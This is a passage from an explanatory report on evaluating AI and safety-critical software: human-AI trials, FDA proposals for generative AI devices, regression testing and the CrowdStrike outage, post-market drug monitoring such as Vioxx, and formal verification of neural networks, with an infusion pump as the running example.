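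Those percentages represent about four and five people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points lower with the models to 6 points higher, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. By the formula used for the pump trial, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, four times the size of the actual groups. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was conclusive. The result gives some reassurance that the models don't have a large effect, but only for novices using models from mid-2025.

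In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and did not always follow correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The participants were not ill, and the models are now old, but a developer would have to run another trial to show that a newer model has closed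 the gap.

Clinicians may do better when they don't have to ask the software the right question. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a tool read clinicians' notes and warned them of possible errors. Clinicians assigned the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed a sample of visits. Slightly fewer of their patients reported not feeling better, but that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study.

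### Guidelines for trials of people using AI

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT checklist, adds 14 items for reports of clinical trials of AI. For example, investigators should state which version of the program they used and how people worked with its output. It mainly covers reporting, and it assumes a medical trial in which the intervention stays the same.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing, running and reporting trials in any field where people use AI. It also calls for fixing the model version for the whole trial, because the company that hosts the model may otherwise change it partway through, and the result will describe a mixture of two products. But the fixed version may be out of date before the trial is published, as happened to Hong and colleagues.

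Contamination is a more serious problem than in most drug trials, because a participant in the control group can open a free chatbot on a phone. If AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly use it, the control group will succeed 45% of the time and the measured benefit will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. The guidelines recommend activity logs or screen recordings to detect this. The main analysis should still be by intention to treat, with a second estimate for the people who followed the rules.

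Other guidelines cover issues that would not arise in a drug trial. Both groups should use the same interface, so that a better screen layout is not mistaken for better AI. Investigators should measure participants' experience with AI before randomising them, and should look for harms such as loss of skill. They should also disclose any free access to a model provided by its maker.

The most demanding recommendation is to require a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference. A trial with 80% power needs about 70% more participants under the stricter threshold. METR's first result, which has a p-value of roughly 0.03 judging by its confidence interval, would count only as suggestive. The increase in cancers detected in the MASAI trial, which has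 a p-value of about 0.002, would pass. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group.

A strict threshold makes sense when a company claims that its product helps people. It is less suitable for testing whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, because the more serious mistake is missing a real effect, and at the same sample size a stricter threshold makes that more likely. In such a trial, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result is significant. The guidelines do suggest equivalence testing, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. By the paper's own account, nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines makes trials more reliable.

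### The FDA's proposal for generative AI devices

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two forthcoming tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. Both have the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

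On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. According to passages quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, developers have traditionally tested a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but a device that accepts any question may have too many for this to be practical. The paper starts from this problem, which is familiar to software testers.

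The FDA is therefore considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Medical schools and licensing boards instead test clinicians' knowledge and then watch them work.

A device would likewise go through two stages. The first is benchmarking, in which the developer tests its medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication on standard sets of cases. The second is clinical confirmation, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists five methods:

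- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which it runs alongside normal care but staff do not act on its output
- conversations with standardised patients, who act out a case
- having clinicians judge its answers
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The developer would test the finished device, not just the language model inside it. The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

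The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An exam is informative about a doctor partly because examiners have long experience of how people who pass it go on to treat patients. Nobody has that experience with language models, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues the models' high scores were a poor guide to how their users would do. The second stage could reveal that kind of failure only if the developer chooses the right method. Shadow deployment would probably have exposed the sepsis model's false alarms, but it could not show what nurses do after a month of them, because nobody acts on the output.

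More than 500 comments had been submitted by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*, and they conflict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but objects to the idea of general "competency". The Chamber wants developers to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where a device is unreliable. It also asks for clear criteria, since two manufacturers could place the same device in different risk categories. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers, not clinicians, to be responsible for safety and performance.

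Lawyers and consultants disagree about how new the proposal is. According to the Mondaq analysis that quotes the comparison with clinicians, the proposal would almost certainly require changes to the law. Lenz thinks the steps before a device goes on sale fit existing processes and "essentially describe verification and validation" under new names. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, but notes that the FDA has not said how much testing each level of risk would require. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

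Lenz mainly criticises the FDA for not discussing how developers should set the criteria a device has to meet. Suppose the pump's developer adds an assistant that recommends infusion rates to nurses. If the developer takes the benchmark's answers from the pump's written requirement, which contains the unit fault, an assistant that recommends 10 millilitres an hour will pass. Shadow deployment would reveal the mistake only if a pharmacist compared the advice with a dose she had worked out herself.

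## Updates and monitoring after approval

The evidence that a developer collects before release describes one version of a product. The molecule in a tablet sold today is the same one that patients took in the trials, so a trial from twenty years ago still counts, and each year of use adds to what doctors know about the drug. A software company may change its program every week, and the evidence it collected before each change describes the earlier version. US rules for medical devices assume a product closer to a drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

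### What to redo after a one-line change

Repeating every test, proof and review after each change would make it very hard for developers to correct mistakes. But relying on all the old evidence is dangerous, since changes made after release caused most of the software recalls that the FDA analysed in the 1990s. Engineers therefore start with a change impact analysis, tracing which requirements the changed code implements, which other parts of the program use its result, and what shares its memory or processor time.

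Teams then rerun old tests, which is called regression testing. A large set of tests can take days, so many teams first run only the tests that use the changed code and leave the rest until just before release. This shortcut can miss indirect effects. For example, a change that slows one line of code can delay other parts of the program that never use that line's result.

The infusion pump's developer could correct the stop rule with a one-line change that replaces the exclusive-or with "or". Another one-line change could make the alarm sound at 80% of the dose limit instead of at the limit.

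| Evidence | Correcting the stop rule | Sounding the alarm at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the stop rule | Rerun, and add the case in which all three conditions are true | Rerun; the results should not change |
| Proof of the stop rule | Run the checker again; the proof should now succeed | Run the checker again; the proof should still succeed |
| Code review | Read the new line and the code that uses it | Do the same, and ask nurses about the extra alarms |
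| Tests on the real hardware | Rerun, because the timing may differ | Rerun, because the timing may differ |
| Failure-free hours | Strictly, start again from zero | Strictly, start again from zero |
| Trial of the alarm | Keep, with a written reason | Repeat |

Rerunning tests and proofs mostly takes computer time, while repeating the trial would be far more expensive. The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much evidence it affects. The corrected stop rule changes behavior only in the one rare combination that the old code got wrong, so nurses would hardly notice, and the developer can defend keeping the trial result. The new alarm setting might pass every software test, but nurses would hear more alarms, and the trial measured how they responded to the old number.

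A regression test can fail even when the change is correct. If a language model wrote the tests from the faulty code, as in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, one of them may require the pump to keep running in the case the developer has just fixed.

### Staged release and rollback

Some faults appear only in use, so careful companies release an update to a small group of machines first, watch them, and then move on to larger groups. If something goes wrong, they roll back the update, returning the machines to the previous version.

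The first group to receive an update has to be large enough, and run it for long enough, to reveal a fault. If an update stops one pump in 1,000 each day, a hospital that tries it on 100 pumps for a day has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. With 1,000 pumps and three days, the chance is 95%.

Rollback works only if the machine can still receive the old version and that version can read any data the new one has saved. A nurse also cannot safely switch versions in the middle of an infusion. Releasing an update in stages limits how many patients a bad update can harm, but the first group still bears the risk, so the developer should do the other tests first.

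### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million. The crashes grounded flights, took television broadcasts off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

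CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs inside the core of Windows to watch for attacks, and a fault there can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the program. It put new program code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own machines and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new kinds of attack did not go through these stages, because the company wanted to respond to attackers quickly and regarded the files as configuration data, not code.

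The underlying fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition file listed 21 fields for one type of attack description, but the code supplied only 20 values. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the missing value. Neither a stress test on 5 March nor four attack descriptions that the company released in March and April revealed the problem.

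On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. An automatic validator compared them with the definition file, which specified 21 values, and approved both. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value that was not in the list, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The validator missed this fault in the same way that the pump's tests miss its unit fault.

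CrowdStrike had relied on the validator, the March test and the earlier releases, but the test and the releases involved different files. Loading the new file on one test machine would probably have revealed the problem, because the crash happened the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain type of notification.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they started. They could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

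By the end of July, CrowdStrike had added a check that the number of fields matches when it builds the program, and another that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing with a specific pattern in every field, and testing every new description before release. New files now go to successively larger groups of machines, with a wait between groups, and customers have more control over when they receive them. The company hired two outside firms to review the code. Staging leaves some customers exposed to a new attack for longer, but even a short first stage would have been enough to catch a fault like this one.

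### Monitoring drugs after approval

Doctors can prescribe a new drug widely as soon as it goes on sale, although the evidence for it is limited. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers quoted in The Hospitalist. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence about harms.

In the US, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also report side effects voluntarily. These reports are useful for detecting rare injuries with few other causes, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult. They are much less useful for detecting common illnesses, because a doctor has little reason to suspect the drug. The FDA also cannot calculate a reliable rate from them, since it does not know how many cases went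 unreported.

*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* lists four legal authorities under which the FDA can require a company to run further studies after approval. If the evidence shows a serious danger, the FDA can add a warning to the drug's label. The most prominent kind is a boxed warning. In the worst cases, the drug comes off the market. Withdrawal resembles a software rollback, except that it cannot undo the harm to patients who have already taken the drug.

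### Vioxx

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a painkiller that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it was unclear whether Vioxx had damaged the heart or, as Merck argued, naproxen had protected it. In 2002 the FDA added the finding to the label, and the drug stayed on sale.

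A later trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This one had a placebo group and was planned to last three years. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Their estimate depends on assumptions about doses and how common heart disease was among the people who took the drug.

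Side-effect reports were unlikely to show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. APPROVe found about 0.7 extra events per 100 patients per year, so a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen roughly one extra case in seven years. Many of those patients were at an age when heart attacks are common. Separating the drug's effect from the background rate took a trial with a placebo group, and by then the drug had been on sale for five years.

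### How often new drugs turn out to have safety problems

New safety concerns after approval are common, though withdrawals like that of Vioxx are unusual. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they counted 123 safety events, affecting 32% of the products (Medical Xpress, 2017). These were three withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

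RAPS reports that events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. These associations may not be causal, since a drug for a very dangerous disease may get both faster approval and closer attention afterwards.

Other counts depend on what the researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons.

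A new warning means that doctors had been prescribing the drug, often for years, without knowing about a danger or how serious it was. This does not show that the approval was a mistake, because the drug may still do more good than harm.

### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

Makers of AI devices may want to retrain the model whenever they have new data, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes and their tests in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what a plan should contain.

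| Part of the plan | What the maker should describe |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it may happen, and whether software will make it automatically |
| Modification protocol: data | How the maker will collect new data and keep test data separate from training data |
| Modification protocol: retraining | What may change in the model, and what triggers retraining |
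| Modification protocol: performance | The study design, the measurements and the pass marks |
| Modification protocol: updates | How users will receive and learn about the change, and how the maker will monitor the device afterwards |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks |

Like a trial protocol, the plan sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The FDA also expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent version could hide a gradual decline. If each update may be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points even though each one passed.

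If a change misses its pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. An assessor should ask how often the maker has repeated tests for this reason, because repeated testing gives a bad update more chances to pass.

A maker's plan for updating a device after approval should cover only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and those changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA will consider automatic updates but expects them to be more complex to review. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

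*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not say why. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes planned in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

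An AI device can also get worse without any change to its software, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Side-effect reports are unlikely to reveal this. According to *AEGIS*, makers don't have to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA, so somebody has to measure accuracy regularly.

### When another company changes the model

Many AI products send their users' questions to a language model that another company runs. That company can replace the model while the product's own code stays the same. Change impact analysis helps little here, because the product's maker has no changed line to trace and any answer might be different. The maker has to rely on regression tests.

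Suppose the pump's developer adds an assistant that recommends infusion rates, and later updates its model. The old and new models each get 990 of 1,000 test cases right. If the new model's ten mistakes are all on different cases from the old model's, ten cases that used to be safe are now dangerous, even though the score is the same. The developer should compare the two models case by case, and run each case several times because a model may give different answers to the same case.

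The developer can ask the model's supplier for a fixed version and for notice before withdrawing it. This gives the developer time to test, but the supplier still decides when the old version disappears. A change control plan may not help much either. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA also wants to know how the maker keeps test data out of training, and a developer who rents a model may be unable to find out what the model's training data contained.

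### Recording which evidence lapses

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that links each piece of evidence to the components it depends on, such as the model, its instructions, and the tools it can use. Each entry records the exact versions tested and a date for review. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component.

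| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the company behind the pump assistant's model made a major change to it, the results on the 1,000 cases would become invalid. A study of how nurses use the advice might need repeating. Tests of a separate program that blocks any rate above the limit would remain valid, because that program does not use the model.

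Srivastava presents the register as an untested proposal and the table as a set of defaults that organisations may tighten. The table does not account for many small patches adding up to a large change. The register also depends on people listing the right components. At CrowdStrike, engineers who thought the March stress test depended only on the program's code would have left the attack descriptions off the list, and the register would not have flagged a problem in July.

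A developer that rents a model from another company may not know whether a change to the model is minor or major. The other company might call a change minor because average scores barely moved, even though the advice on one drug became much worse. The developer should treat any new version of the model as a major change until it has rerun its own test cases.

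## Applying coverage and proof to neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Most of these numbers are weights, which training adjusts until the outputs look right. The program that does the arithmetic is short and has few branches, so one test may run every statement in it, whatever the network has learned. Mistakes are usually in the weights, which code coverage does not examine. Often, nobody has written down the right output for each input. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian by pixel brightness the way an engineer can specify when a pump must stop.

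### A small network for the pump

Suppose the infusion pump has two flow sensors, and its developer trains a network to detect a sensor fault, which is condition C in the stop rule. The readings x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and the network should report a fault when they differ by more than 0.3. Between the inputs and the output it has two units, or neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
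- y = 0.5h₁ + h₂

The network reports a fault if y is above 0.3. Each unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so it is either on or off. The weight of 0.5 should be 1, and because of this one training error the network misses many faults in which the first sensor reads too high.

An engineer could find the bad weight in a network this small by reading through the weights. Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them should be.

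### Neuron coverage and its critics

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage. The DeepXplore tool searched for inputs that switched on new units and caused several networks trained for the same task to disagree. The disagreement served as the test oracle, so nobody had to label each input by hand. The tool exposed thousands of wrong outputs in 15 networks, including some that would have steered a car into a guard rail. This oracle fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as separately written programs sometimes do.

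Other researchers adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, which treats units in one layer as the conditions and a unit in the next layer as the decision. In one version, testers need a pair of inputs. Changing from one input to the other must switch only one unit in a layer on or off, and must also switch a unit in the next layer.

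| Readings | h₁ | h₂ | y | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Fault | Fault |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Fault | Fault |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault | No fault |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | **No fault** | Fault |

The first two tests give the pump's network 100% neuron coverage. Adding the third also satisfies the MC/DC version of coverage, if the fault report counts as the decision. The network passes all three tests. The fourth test reveals the bad weight but activates no new neurons, because the mistake is in how strongly the first neuron counts.

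Full neuron coverage is also too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that 25 randomly chosen inputs can bring coverage close to 100% while leaving wrong behaviour undetected.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that these tests revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. Distorting an image in ways that no camera would may be an easy way to activate more neurons. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of another critical study, found that tests guided by coverage were less effective than tests made by using the slope of the network's output to steer inputs towards a mistake.

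Defenders of coverage have mostly answered with finer measures, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists several. One divides the range of each unit's output into sections and requires a test in each. With ten sections, the pump's developer would need a test in which h₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and that test would reveal the bad weight if somebody knew the right answer. But such measures need many more tests, and researchers still dispute them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) criticised one based on how a whole layer's outputs are distributed.

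*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of neuron coverage on language models as largely unexplored. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and each unit produces an output for every token. In the classic definition, a test covers a unit if any of those outputs exceeds a threshold. In a model that reads from left to right, adding words to the end of a test can therefore raise its coverage but never lower it. A tester could raise the score just by writing longer prompts, so a high score deserves little weight.

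### Proving a property of a network

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property the output should have throughout that region. For the pump, let the region be all pairs of readings between 0.4 and 0.65. These differ by at most 0.25, so the network should report no fault, which means that y should not exceed 0.3. The verifier works forward one layer at a time:

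1. x₁ − x₂ is between −0.25 and 0.25.
2. h₁ and h₂ are therefore each between 0 and 0.25.
3. y is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.375.

This bound is above 0.3, so the verifier has neither proved the property nor found an input that breaks it. The bound is too loose because the third step lets both units reach their maximum together, although one is always off when the other is on. The verifier can deal with this by splitting the problem in two:

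- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y is at most 0.125.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y is at most 0.25.

Both limits are below 0.3, so the property holds for every pair of readings in the region. This method is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that the number of cases may double with each unit that could be on or off, so 300 such units could produce more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

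Good verifiers therefore tighten the bounds before they split. Instead of a single number, they keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. Between −0.25 and 0.25, max(0, z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.125. Writing d for x₁ − x₂ gives

h₁ ≤ 0.5d + 0.125

h₂ ≤ −0.5d + 0.125

y = 0.5h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.1875 − 0.25d

Since d is at least −0.25, y is at most 0.25, and the verifier needs no split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on this combination of straight-line bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

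A second property exposes the bad weight. If the first reading is between 0.8 and 0.9 and the second is between 0.3 and 0.4, the readings differ by at least 0.4 and the network should report a fault. But h₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and h₂ is 0, so y is between 0.2 and 0.3 and the network does not report a fault anywhere in this region. The verifier can return any pair of readings in the region as a counterexample. It finds the mistake that coverage missed only because somebody specified what the network should do in this region.

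For images, researchers usually take one that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the label stays the same under any small change to its pixels. This way, they don't have to define what makes a label correct. A proof of this kind of robustness covers far more images than any set of tests could. But it applies only to images close to the ones the researchers chose, and small pixel changes are a poor model of rain or a dirty lens.

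### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers produced a very large table of scores for possible manoeuvres, and researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, such as a sharp left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

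Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is almost straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed each tool 116 seconds per problem.

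ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles, but not as ranges of pixel values in a camera image.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest contest, in July 2026. It set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, of which these are examples:

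| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable in a defined situation |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to every pixel do not change the label |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Slight changes to every pixel do not change the label |
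| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

The tools attempted problems of these sizes but did not necessarily solve them all. In 2025 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026. A team using the coding agent Claude Code built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months.

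The ViT networks are transformers, the same general design as language models, but they have only two or three layers so that verifiers can check them. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A large language model can have a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as one of these networks.

The safeNLP benchmark illustrates the current limits of proof for systems that process language. A separate language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier examines only a tiny network that sorts those numbers into two classes, so the proof does not cover the language model. To define each region to be verified, the researchers reworded a sentence in various ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A user's own wording may fall outside that box, and so outside the proof.

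Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2025 competition, the organisers counted some answers from three tools as incorrect, but none from the winner. Most of the incorrect answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose positive results are not claimed to be proofs. Every problem in one benchmark, SoundnessBench, has a hidden counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

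The organisers also found that the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A developer should therefore check results close to the limit on the hardware the product will use. Kaulen and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that another program can check, as some program verifiers already do.

### AI with quantitative safety guarantees

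In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed aiming for much more than robustness near an image. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

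Critics object that nobody can write the first two parts, the world model and the definition of harm, well enough. If the world model leaves out something important, a valid proof may not hold in the real world. Harm is at least as difficult to define. A rule that a drug pump must never deliver more than 10 milligrams an hour is easy to state, but a pump that delivers nothing would satisfy it, and the patient might die for lack of the drug.

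Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use. Where the model is uncertain, they say, it should allow for more possible effects than will really occur. It can also consist of many models with a probability for each. These replies are convincing for a pump, which has few possible actions, but weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. A cautious model of those people would have to allow for almost anything, so the verifier would reject almost every answer.

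The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worked out ways to limit the probability of harm when an AI system is unsure which of several theories about the world is true. The result is mathematical, and a developer would still need a workable definition of harm to use it.

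Small working examples with all three parts exist, and some are among the competition's benchmarks. In one, the task is to prove that a network can keep a simulated drone stable. The specification is a mathematical condition for stability, and the world model is a second network trained to imitate the drone's physics. In another, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and an image generator with four inputs stands in for the camera and the runway. The tools can prove something about every image the generator can produce, but the real camera may capture something the generator cannot produce, such as a puddle. Both cases support the critics' point about world models, even though the systems are simple and their makers could choose what to prove.

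Proofs about ordinary programs largely avoid this problem, because the rules of the programming language serve as the world model.

### Rules for aircraft

Aviation's existing standards assume that people design software for other people to read, and that an assessor can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Neither assumption holds for a trained neural network. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for machine learning since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that keeps the old standards for everything around the network and adds new requirements for the network itself. EASA, the European regulator, takes a similar approach in its guidance.

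| Existing requirement | What happens to it for a trained network |
|---|---|
| Analyse hazards and set a level | Kept |
| State what the whole system must do | Kept, with targets for the network's performance and the quality of its data |
| Trace the detailed design to requirements | Replaced by control of the data and the training process |
| Measure how much of the code the tests ran | Kept for ordinary code; for the network, the developer shows that the data cover the intended operating conditions |
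| Verify the program on its hardware | Kept |

EASA asks the developer to define the operating conditions, such as weather, altitude and the state of the sensors. The training and test data must represent these conditions, and the test data must stay separate from the training data. This approach resembles using an operational profile to estimate failure rates, and it fails in the same way if the aircraft meets conditions that nobody listed.

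The first issue of ARP6983 will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis assigns a level above C, so it excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Level C does not require MC/DC, so the committee has not had to find a substitute for it.

Under these rules, the pump's developer could not use the sensor network, because the stop function belongs at Level A. She would do better to write ordinary code that subtracts one reading from the other and compares the difference with 0.3.

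EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, now due by the end of 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target.

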